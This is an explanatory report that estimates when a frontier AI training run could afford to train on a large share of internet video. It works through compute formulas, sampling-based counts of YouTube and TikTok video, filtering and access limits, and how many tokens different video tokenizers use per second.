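# Projecting when training on a large share of internet video becomes affordable

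## What the projection estimates and the quantities it needs

A training run is a long computation in which an AI model processes a body of data and adjusts itself to predict that data better. The largest models have trained mostly on text, and the supply of text is finite. Video is an obvious additional source, since people have put trillions of seconds of it on the internet. Training on a large share of it would take an enormous amount of computing, but the computing used in the largest training runs has been multiplying every year, so a run that nobody could pay for in one year may be ordinary a few years later. The projection estimates when one of these runs could include a large share of the internet's video, and whether that date falls before or after 2030.

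### The terms of the question

"A large share" needs a number, and seconds of video are the natural unit. Bytes are less useful because, as *Will we run out of data?* (2022) points out, the storage size of the same material can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the compression. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the total at about 10 trillion seconds. Half of that, 5 trillion seconds or nearly 160,000 years of footage, is a reasonable reading of "a large share". The threshold is a choice, and a forecaster who prefers a tenth will get an earlier date. But a curated collection of, say, a million hours is too small to count, since its 3.6 billion seconds are less than a thousandth of the 5 trillion.

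A *frontier run* is the training run that uses the most compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) of any at a given date. This definition ties the projection to the biggest general-purpose models. A projection for specialised models would start from a much lower base, because in 2024 the purely visual model with the most training compute in Epoch AI's database had used about a hundredth as much as the leading language models. A frontier run also trains on text, code and images, so only a fraction of its compute, the *budget share*, goes to video.

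The video is *affordable* once the budget share of a frontier run covers the compute that the video requires. The *crossover date* is the first date when this happens. Developers' spending and *price-performance* (the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys) enter the projection through the growth of the frontier run, so the definition needs no dollar threshold.

Three claims sit close together here, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

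The run is technically feasible if enough electricity, chips and data exist for somebody to carry it out. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would likely be technically feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest limits.

Whether the run is affordable depends on how much developers spend on their largest runs. Epoch AI treated this question separately from feasibility. It estimated that the hardware for a run of 2e29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion, and left open whether anyone would spend that much.

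A developer would also have to choose to train on video rather than use the same compute for more text, machine-generated data or a larger model. In 2024, Epoch AI cited work in which training on speech and text together had improved results, but found too little research on transfer between kinds of data to conclude that training on video would improve a model's performance outside video.

The crossover date marks only when the training run becomes affordable. That date could pass without anyone training such a model, and legal or technical barriers to collecting the video could delay the run regardless of budget.

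### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A model processes text and video as *tokens*. A token is a piece of a word or a small block of video compressed by a separate network, the *video tokenizer*. Without a common unit like this, the sizes of different datasets can't be added together. Our World in Data (2026) notes that text datasets might be measured in tokens and video datasets in clips.

The *token rate* is the number of tokens used to represent one second of video. At an assumed 200 tokens a second, the 5 trillion seconds become 1e15 (a quadrillion) tokens. The rate depends heavily on what information from the video the developer wants to train on. If a transcript of the soundtrack were enough, the rate would be about 3 tokens a second, the figure Epoch AI used for podcasts, and 5 trillion seconds would become only 15 trillion tokens even if someone were talking the whole time. That is about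 the size of the largest text datasets known in 2024, so a forecast that counted transcripts as video would put the date in the past.

*Parameters*, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token, while a sparse model uses only some of them, called the *active parameters*. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, not to be confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in wide use in 2024, performs about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took around 2e25 FLOP.

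One rule connects these quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

In the forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction, each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding 4 for a total of 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this rule, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same count. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters for one *pass* (one complete use of the dataset) through the quadrillion tokens would need 6 × 1e11 × 1e15 = 6e26 FLOP, thirty times the total for GPT-4. A second pass would double that. For a sparse model, counting all the parameters instead of only the active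 ones would inflate the estimate by the ratio of total to active parameters.

The rule leaves out the compute for attention, an operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. Most large models are transformers, which use attention, and the compute it needs per token grows with the length of the sequence. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives this compute per token as 6 × sequence length × model width × number of layers, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Attention usually took less than 10 per cent of the total compute for the models in the GPT-3 paper, but video makes long sequences. On Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, attention takes as much compute as everything else once the sequence is twelve times as long as the model is wide. For a width of 16,384, that is about 197,000 tokens, or sixteen minutes of video at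 200 tokens a second. The simple rule is good enough for a forecast if the developer trains on clips well under that length.

### Compute-optimal training

The rule needs a model size, and a developer can choose almost any size for a given dataset. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model can be trained on fewer tokens. *Compute-optimal* training uses the combination of model size and tokens that gives the lowest prediction error for that compute. To find this combination, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They analyzed the results in three ways and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as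 much data for ten times the compute.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives.

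Under this rule, the model grows with the data. With one parameter for every 20 tokens, the compute is 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens, or 0.3 × tokens², so doubling the amount of video quadruples the compute. Training on the quadrillion tokens would take a model of 50 trillion parameters and 3e29 FLOP. This is 500 times the compute for the 100-billion-parameter model, and somewhat more than Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030.

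There are good reasons not to treat the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a constant. Hoffmann and colleagues published projections up to 10 trillion parameters and 1.3e28 FLOP, but their fixed-compute experiments stopped at 3e21 FLOP. They worked with text and code, and they expected a similar trade-off for other kinds of data but did not test it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that others have confirmed that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, but also that one group found a lower ratio of tokens to parameters to be best when the data is of higher quality.

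Developers also often overtrain on purpose, training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal because it is cheaper to run afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of data on models that anyone can download, recent models in August 2025 had been trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the 2022 ratio, which would be about 400 tokens per parameter. At 400, training on the quadrillion tokens would take 2.5 trillion parameters and 1.5e28 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute-optimal figure. The *model-size rule* (whether the model is of fixed size, grows with the video or takes its size from a run shared with text) is therefore one of a projection's main assumptions, and the projection should state it.

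### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

Epoch AI's analysis carries out most of this calculation. It starts with the 10 trillion seconds of video, a figure based on an estimate of about 14 billion YouTube videos averaging 615 seconds, and adds a similar number of images. It then assumes 22 tokens for each image and each second of video.

The figure of 22 comes from an image tokenizer. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber et al., 2024) showed that 32 tokens can encode an image of 256 × 256 pixels, where earlier methods took 256 or 1,024. Each token is an entry from a fixed dictionary, and an entry carries more information when the dictionary is larger. Epoch AI assumed the dictionary had 2,048 (2^11) entries, which is 11 bits per token. A typical text token has 16 bits, so Epoch converted 32 image tokens into 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. The final version of the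 tokenizer has 4,096 entries, or 12 bits per token, which would give 24 text tokens.

That slip hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the code describes one small still picture, so applying it to video assumes that a second of footage holds no more than one such picture. The conversion also measures information, but the cost of training depends on how many tokens the model processes, which would be 32.

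At 22 tokens each, the 20 trillion images and seconds of video come to 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI gave as roughly 400 trillion. Video accounts for half. Text on the indexed web came to about 500 trillion tokens, so adding images and video brings the total to 940 trillion and raises compute-optimal compute by a factor of about 3.5. The analysis also suggests that images and video might each contribute as much as text, and so permit training runs ten times larger, but its central figures imply this smaller increase.

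Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The estimate includes every kind of data and accounts for quality, repeated passes and better tokenizers. Another passage gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, which fits the FLOP figures slightly better. These ranges are 80 per cent intervals from a simulation that draws each input at random from a range of plausible values. The table compares Epoch AI's central values with its illustrative high case, which shows how the top of the range could be reached.

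| Input | Central value | High case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web, in tokens | 500 trillion | 2 quadrillion | 4 |
| Images and seconds of video together | 20 trillion | 40 trillion | 2 |
| Tokens per image or second of video | 22 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Growth of the stock by 2030 | 1.5 times (text) | 2 times | 1.3 |
| Share kept after filtering × passes | 1/5 × 5 = 1 (text) | 1/5 × 10 = 2 | 2 |

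None of the ratios is extreme, but they multiply, and compute-optimal training FLOP grows with the square of the number of tokens. A fiftyfold range in tokens therefore becomes a roughly three-thousandfold range in FLOP. The simulation also assumes that the stocks of text, images and video tend to be high or low together, which widens the range at both ends.

The token rate is the least certain of these inputs, and the high case does not use its full range. Epoch AI allowed anything from 2 to 290 tokens a second, which it called "an extremely rough guess". The low end is roughly the content of speech, and the high end comes from an image tokenizer that uses 256 tokens, each from a large dictionary, for a single picture. Training only on 10 trillion seconds of video would mean 20 trillion tokens at the low end and 2.9 quadrillion at the high end. If training is compute-optimal, the range in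 this one input moves the compute required from 1.2e26 to 2.5e30 FLOP, a factor of about 20,000.

Epoch AI made these estimates to answer a different question, which was whether a shortage of data would stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year until 2030. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), an update of the 2022 paper of that name, had addressed the same question for text alone. It projected that models would use up a stock of some 300 trillion tokens between 2026 and 2032. Both studies treat data as a limit on compute, whereas a projection of affordability treats it as a cost, so some inputs have the opposite effect. A high token rate raises Epoch AI's limit and leaves more room for growth, but it also makes the video more expensive to train on and delays the crossover date. The range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens can't be used as a range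 for video, because it includes text, images and repeated passes.

### The steps in order

1. Estimate the *video stock*, the total seconds of video on the internet, and multiply it by the *usable share*, the fraction left after limits on access, removal of duplicates and filtering for quality. In the example 5 trillion seconds remain.
2. Multiply the seconds by the token rate. At 200 tokens a second the example comes to 1e15 tokens.
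3. Choose a model-size rule and a number of passes, and apply the factor of 6. One pass through the example costs anything from 6e26 FLOP, for a model of 100 billion active parameters, to 3e29 FLOP for a compute-optimal one.
4. Estimate the compute of the present frontier run and its *annual growth factor*, the number by which that compute multiplies each year.
5. Set the budget share and find the crossover date.
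6. Change the assumptions and see which of them carry the date across 2030. They do not act independently: a doubled token rate doubles the compute for a model of fixed size and quadruples it for a compute-optimal one.

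## How much video exists and how much of it could be used

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 10 trillion seconds of video on YouTube alone, but YouTube does not disclose how much video it holds. A forecaster can estimate the total by multiplying the upload rate by time, or by sampling videos at random to estimate how many exist and multiplying that number by their average length.

### Multiplying the upload rate by time

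The usual figure for YouTube uploads is 500 hours of video a minute, which Scholastic Science World's *Numbers in the News* repeated in 2025 for the site's twentieth birthday. That is 1.8 million seconds of video a minute, or about 950 billion seconds a year. Ten years at that rate would produce about 9.5 trillion seconds.

The result is close to Epoch AI's figure, but the method assumes that people uploaded as much in the first year as in the last, although the platform grew enormously in between. It also counts videos that the uploader later deleted or made private.

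### Counting videos by random sampling

Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its web address. There are 2^64 possible identifiers, about 18.4 quintillion, and the ones in use are scattered randomly among them, so the fraction of random guesses that match a video, multiplied by 2^64, gives an estimate of the number of videos. *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used this method on data from the last three months of 2022.

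Guessing one identifier at a time would have taken far too long, so the team used shortcuts in YouTube's search function to test roughly 32,000 at once (Zuckerman, 2023, *How big is YouTube?*). It collected just over 10,000 videos, and TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that each one took about 1.87 billion failed guesses. Dividing the 18.4 quintillion possible identifiers by 1.87 billion gives 9.9 billion public videos. With 10,000 hits, random error in the estimate would be only about 1 per cent.

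The team then adopted a faster method, which other researchers had proposed in 2011. A search for five characters returns up to 20 videos whose identifiers begin with those characters followed by a hyphen. Nobody outside YouTube is sure why this works, so the team compared the results with its slower sample and found them similar. In December 2023 Zuckerman estimated that YouTube had 13.3 billion videos. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, estimate nearly 15 billion for June 2024.

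To turn videos into seconds, the count needs a mean length. A summary of the 2022 sample on the website Societas gives 615 seconds, the figure Epoch AI used. The summary calls this the median, but it also reports that 82 per cent of the videos run ten minutes or less, so 615 seconds can only be the mean. The difference is large, because a few long videos pull the mean far above the typical length. McGrady and his co-authors measured both for four languages in samples from late 2023 and early 2024:

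| Language | Median length, all videos (seconds) | Mean length, all videos (seconds) | Mean length, 2023 uploads (seconds) | Share of videos uploaded in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 119 | 635 | 460 | 26% |
| Spanish | 148 | 591 | 458 | 26% |
| Hindi | 29 | 196 | 145 | 51% |
| Russian | 98 | 619 | 373 | 31% |

A forecaster who multiplied by the median would underestimate the stock several times over.

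The 615-second mean also looks a little out of date. Weighting the four languages by how many videos each has in the sample gives a mean of roughly 530 seconds, because Hindi videos are short and mostly recent. The four languages make up a little over half of the sample, so the true mean could differ. 15 billion videos would total 8 trillion seconds at a mean of 530 seconds, or 9.2 trillion at 615.

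### Why the two methods differ

The two totals are similar, but partly by coincidence. About 9.3 billion of the public videos in the 2022 sample were uploaded from 2013 to 2022. At 615 seconds each, they total 5.7 trillion seconds, 60 per cent of what a steady upload rate of 500 hours a minute would have produced over that decade.

Some of the gap must come from assuming a constant upload rate of 500 hours a minute, the commonly cited figure, which is far too high for the early years and probably too low for recent ones. The videos from 2013 that were still public in 2022 amount to about 60 hours a minute. Zuckerman estimates that people posted over 4 billion videos in 2023. Weighting the four languages again gives an average length of about 350 seconds for that year's uploads, for a total of 1.4 trillion seconds, or about 740 hours a minute.

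Deleted and private videos account for the rest, though nobody has measured how many there are on YouTube. The random samples contain only public videos, so they leave out both private videos and *unlisted* ones, which anyone with the link can watch but do not appear in search results. The sampling estimate is the better base for a projection because it counts videos that still exist and that somebody outside YouTube could at least find.

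### TikTok and other platforms

TikTok's identifiers are easier to narrow down because the first half of each one records the second when the user posted. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) used this to collect more than 99 per cent of the posts from one full hour in April 2024, along with one minute from every hour of a day. Their study, published in a journal as *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026), estimates that users made 269 million posts that day.

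The posts averaged about 20 seconds. If the day was typical, TikTok received 5.4 billion seconds of video a day, or about 2 trillion a year, which is more than YouTube's 1.4 trillion. However, much of it soon becomes inaccessible. Users or the platform had deleted about 23 per cent of the some 12 million posts from the sampled hour, and another 23 per cent were private. Steel and his co-authors could still reach about 5 million, which suggests perhaps 0.8 trillion reachable seconds a year.

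This figure is a rate of posting, so estimating the total stock from it has the same weakness as the upload method. Five years at the 2024 rate would add up to 4 trillion reachable seconds. The true figure could be lower if TikTok was smaller in the earlier years or if users keep deleting old posts. A random sample across TikTok's whole history would settle the question. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws such a sample, but each one takes months to collect, compared with hours for YouTube.

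Facebook, Instagram and the large Chinese video sites hold more again. Without comparable samples, any figure for them is a guess.

### How fast the stock grows

The upload dates in the 2022 sample imply that the number of public videos rose from 3.8 billion at the end of 2019 to 9.9 billion at the end of 2022, or 35 to 39 per cent a year. This somewhat overstates the growth because the 2019 total omits videos that were public then but had disappeared by 2022. Comparing samples taken at different dates avoids this problem and gives growth of about 30 per cent a year, from 9.9 billion in late 2022 to nearly 15 billion in June 2024.

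The total length of video on YouTube grows more slowly than the number of videos because new videos are shorter. YouTube introduced its short-form service, Shorts, in 2020 to compete with TikTok, and launched it first in India, whose government had just banned TikTok. Half of all Hindi videos in the samples dated from 2023, and the median length of that year's uploads was between 21 and 39 seconds in all four languages. Uploads from 2023 added 1.4 trillion seconds, or about 23 per cent, to a stock of some 6 trillion.

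Starting from 8 trillion seconds of video in mid-2024, YouTube would reach about 11 trillion in late 2026 and 16 trillion at the start of 2030 if it added a constant 1.4 trillion a year. If the total grew by 20 per cent a year instead, it would reach about 12 trillion and 22 trillion on those dates. In both projections the total at least doubles between 2024 and 2030, whereas Epoch AI expected text on the indexed web to grow by half. Neither projection accounts for machine-generated video, which could raise the total quickly but add little worth training on.

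This growth affects the forecast only if the forecaster defines the target as a fixed share of the stock. That target grows with the stock, though much more slowly than training compute has been growing. A target of 5 trillion seconds stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the stock each year.

### What filtering would remove

Much of YouTube is very different from the videos that most people watch there. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure sampled YouTube videos at random and found homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings, manipulated still photos and barely audible three-second clips (*5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, 2023). To see how common such material is, its researchers watched and classified 1,000 of the videos.

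They found that 15.5 per cent of the videos showed only still images. A model could learn from the soundtrack of such a video, but the picture adds almost nothing after the first frame. In 4.8 per cent, the material clearly did not belong to the uploader, such as a clip from a film. That figure is only a rough guide to duplication, because a copied video may show no sign of its origin and a film clip may appear on YouTube only once. Nearly 30 per cent of the videos were about video games. A developer might want some of that footage, but probably not all of it.

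These are shares of videos, which can differ greatly from shares of seconds. In the English sample, 40 per cent of videos last a minute or less, but even if each were as long as its length bracket allows, they would hold only 2.5 per cent of the seconds. The 31 per cent of videos that run longer than five minutes hold at least 87 per cent. Removing every short clip would therefore hardly change the total number of seconds, while excluding long, uneventful recordings, such as game streams or meetings, could cut it sharply.

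If still images and borrowed material make up the same share of total running time as they do of the number of videos, removing both would leave about 80 per cent of the stock. Much of what remained would still be repetitive or badly shot. The hand-coders judged the camera shaky in 52 per cent of the videos. A developer building a video generator would have reason to reject most of the shaky videos, but a general-purpose model might still learn something from them about how objects and people move.

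Selecting videos by popularity would exclude far more footage. Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) reports that channels with at least 250,000 subscribers posted 48,486 hours of video in the first week of 2019. At an upload rate of 500 hours a minute, YouTube as a whole would have received about 5 million hours that week. The weekly total is nearer 3 million hours if only the 2019 uploads still public in 2022 are counted. The popular channels therefore supplied between 1 and 2 per cent of the footage. A developer who kept only their videos would have roughly 100 to 200 billion seconds out of 10 trillion, which is too little to count as a large share.

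A reasonable strict case lies between these extremes. Epoch AI's fraction for text, a fifth, is a usable figure for video, although the two may differ. The usable share of video could be lower, since so much of it is near-static or made for a handful of friends. It could also be higher, since footage of an ordinary street carries information about the physical world even if nobody would choose to watch it. With 20 per cent as the strict case and 80 per cent as the light one, the geometric mean is 40 per cent. This middle value is a judgement, and it has the least support of any number in this part of the calculation.

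### Who can obtain the video

Filtering removes footage that a developer doesn't want. Access also limits how much video a developer can use, and it varies too much between developers for an average to describe any of them.

Google owns YouTube and holds every video on it, including the private and unlisted ones that random samples miss. Other developers have to download what they can or pay for a licence. Some have evidently downloaded a lot. McGrady and his co-authors cite an April 2024 *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Google had used YouTube as a source of text for their language models. According to that report, OpenAI built Whisper, its speech-recognition software, to process YouTube videos in bulk.

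Downloading has since become harder. Zheng and colleagues write that YouTube has become quicker to slow down or block addresses that send it many automated requests, which they attribute at least partly to companies collecting AI training data. YouTube has also begun switching to a new streaming method that hides the direct links that downloading tools relied on. The volunteers who maintain those tools have found workarounds, but the tools often stop working for a time.

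These obstacles already hamper researchers who want a few hundred thousand videos. To collect 5 trillion seconds within a year, a developer would have to download about 160,000 seconds of video every second. YouTube would very likely notice that before long.

The law could matter as much as the technology. A licence from a platform, or a court ruling on whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted video, could make most existing video usable or unusable at once. Google is in a stronger position than anyone else, but it still faces some risk because it does not own the rights to everything in the videos it holds. The hand-coders found that 40.5 per cent of videos consisted entirely or almost entirely of music, much of it presumably belonging to someone other than the uploader. Privacy is another difficulty. Half of the English videos had 38 views or fewer, and Zheng and colleagues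 restrict access to their samples because many uploaders appear to be sharing moments of their lives with a small circle, even though the videos are public.

Forecasters can't extrapolate contracts and court decisions from a trend, so it is more informative to calculate how many seconds of video a developer with full access could use, then reduce that number for other developers.

### Low, central and high values

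A fair central estimate for the stock of internet video in late 2026 is 12 trillion seconds, in line with the faster of the two growth paths for YouTube alone. The low estimate of 10 trillion allows for a shorter mean video length and slower uploads. The high estimate of 20 trillion adds 4 trillion to the central estimate for TikTok and an arbitrary 4 trillion for all other platforms.

| | Low | Central | High |
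|---|---|---|---|
| Video stock, late 2026 (trillion seconds) | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Share kept after removing duplicates and filtering | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Usable seconds with full access (trillion) | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Usable seconds with access to a tenth of the stock (trillion) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The highest estimate for full access is eight times the lowest, and differences in filtering account for more of that range than differences in the size of the stock. The last row is an illustration, since no one knows what fraction of the video an outside developer could collect.

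The running example, half of 10 trillion seconds, matches the central value for full access. The 10 trillion is well supported, since random sampling supports a figure of 8 to 9 trillion for YouTube in mid-2024 and the total has almost certainly passed 10 trillion since. The evidence for using half is much weaker, because that share depends on how strictly the developer filters. A developer as selective as Epoch AI assumed for text would keep only 2 trillion seconds. If the developer wanted the same 40 per cent of YouTube at the start of 2030, the target would be 6 to 9 trillion seconds.

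The strongest objection to the example is access to the data. Google could plausibly use a dataset of five trillion seconds of video, but any other developer would need to license a large part of YouTube or download videos on a scale that YouTube is trying to prevent.

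## How many tokens a second of video becomes

A developer must decide how much of each second of video the model will process. A second of 720p video (1280 × 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second contains about 22 million pixels. Existing systems convert a second of video into between under a hundred and tens of thousands of tokens. This range is far wider than the range of estimates for the video stock.

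### How a tokenizer shrinks the video

A video tokenizer usually consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns the pixels into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the video from those numbers. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt video and the original, so the encoder learns to keep the information that matters most for rebuilding it. The main model then trains on the encoder's output instead of the pixels.

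Most tokenizers arrange their tokens in a grid of height, width and time. The encoder merges neighbouring positions in stages until each token stands for a block of pixels, and the size of the block sets the token rate:

tokens per second = (height ÷ s) × (width ÷ s) × (frames per second ÷ t)

Here s is the side of the block in pixels and t is its length in frames. Suppose a tokenizer with s = 16 and t = 8 compresses 720p video at 24 frames a second. It divides the height into 720 ÷ 16 = 45 blocks, the width into 1280 ÷ 16 = 80, and each second into 24 ÷ 8 = 3. That makes 45 × 80 × 3 = 10,800 tokens a second, each covering 2,048 pixels. At this rate, the 5 trillion seconds of video in the running example become 5.4e16 tokens, 54 times as many as at 200 tokens a second.

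Short clips produce slightly more tokens than the formula gives, because many tokenizers encode the first frame on its own so that the same network can handle still images. In NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, for example, a clip of 1 + T frames becomes 1 + T/t steps in time, according to *Diffusion-Based Imaginative Coordination for Bimanual Manipulation* (2025).

A tokenizer's published compression factors can also mislead, because the main model may merge tokens before processing them. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a family of video generators built to help train robots and self-driving cars. Some of them use a tokenizer that compresses by 8 × 8 in space and 8 in time, then merge its tokens in spatial groups of 2 × 2. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 × 704 pixels therefore becomes 80 × 44 × 16 = 56,320 tokens. At 24 frames a second, that is about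 11,000 tokens a second, a quarter of what the tokenizer's factors alone would suggest.

Tokens also differ in how much they hold. A discrete token is an entry from a fixed dictionary, and a continuous token is a short list of numbers. The continuous Cosmos tokens have 16 numbers each. *TurboVSR* (2025), a paper on sharpening low-resolution video, uses a tokenizer called LTX-VAE that compresses by 32 × 32 in space and 8 in time but gives each token 128 numbers. Compared with the Cosmos tokenizer before the 2 × 2 grouping, LTX-VAE produces a sixteenth of the tokens and half of the numbers. Putting more numbers in each token adds almost nothing to the training compute, so a developer can reduce that compute by using fewer, denser tokens, though a model may not learn as well from them.

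A tokenizer can also produce more tokens with fewer numbers in each. *Autoregressive Video Autoencoder with Decoupled Temporal and Spatial Context* (2025) presents one that merges fewer frames than its rivals but uses at most a quarter as many numbers per token. The total count of numbers is no larger than theirs, but a model would have more tokens to process. A tokenizer's headline compression ratio is therefore a poor guide to training cost.

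*TrackTok* (2026) recommends comparing tokens per pixel of input, since using 1,024 tokens for a clip at 256 × 256 pixels compresses the video four times as much as using 1,024 tokens for the same clip at 128 × 128. The worked example has one token per 2,048 pixels, the same ratio as the *TrackTok* setting of 128 tokens for 16 frames at 128 × 128.

### What heavier compression costs

Papers on tokenizers mostly report how well the decoder rebuilds the video. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel-by-pixel error in decibels. A higher PSNR is better, and a drop of 3 decibels means the squared error has doubled. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the overall statistics of the rebuilt videos with those of the originals, and lower is better. A decoder that produces realistic but incorrect texture can do well on FVD while getting many pixels wrong.

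The Cosmos paper shows the trade-off unusually clearly because NVIDIA trained three discrete versions of one tokenizer in the same way and tested them on the same 500 videos of robots, driving, first-person activity and general web content.

| Compression (time × height × width) | Tokens per second for 720p at 24 frames a second | PSNR (decibels) | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 × 8 | 86,400 | 32.0 | 20 |
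| 8 × 8 × 8 | 43,200 | 31.0 | 44 |
| 8 × 16 × 16 | 10,800 | 28.9 | 113 |

Cutting the tokens by a factor of eight doubled the squared error and made FVD nearly six times worse. NVIDIA's video generators sometimes produced distorted video when they used the strongest compression, so the company adapted a separate 7-billion-parameter model to repair their output.

Liu made a larger claim in *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available*, an NVIDIA blog post of January 2025, writing that the tokenizers delivered eight times more total compression than the best existing methods. The paper's results only partly support this. The version that compresses most used an eighth as many tokens as OmniTokenizer, an earlier discrete tokenizer, and beat it on PSNR (28.9 against 25.3 decibels), but its FVD, where lower is better, was about twice as high (113 against 54). VideoGPT's tokenizer,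 which uses smaller blocks of 4 × 4 × 4, scored better than all three versions on both measures.

### NVIDIA's 9,000 trillion tokens

The same post contains the largest token count anyone has claimed for a video model. Liu wrote that the Cosmos models had trained on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of video. Twenty million hours is 72 billion seconds, so the claim implies 125,000 tokens per second of footage.

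*NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, an unofficial analysis on the website LifeArchitect, shows where such a number could come from. Compressing 1920 × 1080 video at 30 frames a second by a factor of 8 in width, height and time gives 240 × 135 × 3.75 = 121,500 tokens a second, or about 8,750 trillion tokens for the whole collection. The claimed number is therefore plausible for the raw footage at high resolution, before the generator merges any tokens.

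The Cosmos models cannot have trained on 9,000 trillion tokens. According to the Cosmos paper, NVIDIA trained all of them on 10,000 H100 chips in three months. Running nonstop at full 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 8e25 FLOP in that time. One pass through 9,000 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 4e9 × 9e15 = 2.2e26 FLOP for even the smallest base model, which has 4 billion parameters. That is nearly three times what the cluster could perform.

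The paper also reports that NVIDIA filtered the 20 million hours down to about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds. If the clips average 30 seconds, as the LifeArchitect analysis assumes, they total 3 billion seconds, or about 32 trillion tokens at 10,800 tokens a second. NVIDIA gave a similar figure for the successor model, Cosmos 3. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports 20 trillion tokens, including 400 million videos and nearly a billion images. A forecaster who used 125,000 tokens a second would therefore overstate the rate at which NVIDIA trained its generators more than tenfold.

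### Tokenizers that abandon the fixed grid

A grid assigns as many tokens to a blank wall as to a crowd. One-dimensional tokenizers, which *LARP* (2024) developed for video, tie each token less closely to one place in the picture. As *AVTok* (2026) describes, the encoder first represents the video as patches, and then a fixed set of learned queries each collects information from the whole clip. Each query yields one token, so the designer can choose the token count directly, whatever the resolution. These tokens have no natural order, which is awkward for a model that predicts one token after another. *LARP* therefore trains a small predictive model alongside the tokenizer so that the tokens form a sequence that is easier to predict.

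*VideoFlexTok* (2026), from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, still divides video into time steps but orders the tokens within each step from coarse to fine. During training it removes a random number of tokens from the end of each step, which forces the most useful information into the first tokens. The decoder is a generative model that fills in what the tokens leave out. With 32 tokens per step, a 10-second clip of 81 frames at 256 × 256 pixels takes 672 tokens, or 67 a second. A comparable grid takes 5,376 tokens.

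An experiment in the paper shows what the first tokens contain. The researchers kept only the first one or two tokens per step from a video of a rolling orange and edited the first frame to turn the orange into an apple. Given those tokens and the edited frame, the decoder produced a rolling apple. In most such tests, the motion came from the tokens and the appearance from the edited frame.

Adaptive tokenizers vary the number of tokens with the video's content. *InfoTok* (Ye, He et al., 2025) justifies this with information theory. If four videos occur with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the dictionary has only two entries, a fixed-length code needs two tokens for each video. Giving the most common video one token, the next two and the others three lowers the average to 1.75.

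The paper's tokenizer starts from the Cosmos grid of 4 × 8 × 8, estimates how hard each part of a video is to reconstruct, and drops the least informative tokens. When it keeps three-quarters of them, the total is 81 per cent of the original data, including the record of which tokens it kept. Quality on the 256-pixel test videos is unchanged, with a PSNR of 30.1 decibels against 30.0 and an FVD of 49 for both. With half the tokens, PSNR falls to 29.3 decibels and FVD rises to 70, so the paper's claim of saving about 50 per cent without loss holds only against weaker tokenizers.

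*Keep-or-Drop?* (2026) takes a similar approach and uses an average of 366 tokens, out of a maximum of 512, for 16 frames at 256 × 256 pixels. When the researchers increased the penalty on tokens until fewer than seven remained per clip, reconstruction quality suffered, with PSNR falling to 19.6 decibels and FVD rising to 864.

### Assistants and action models

A multimodal assistant such as Google's Gemini has to answer questions about a video but doesn't need to reconstruct it, so it saves tokens mainly by skipping frames. Google's developer documentation for Gemini 2.5 gave 258 tokens per frame at the standard setting and a default sampling rate of one frame per second. That makes 258 tokens per second of video, which covers only one of the 24 or 30 frames in that second.

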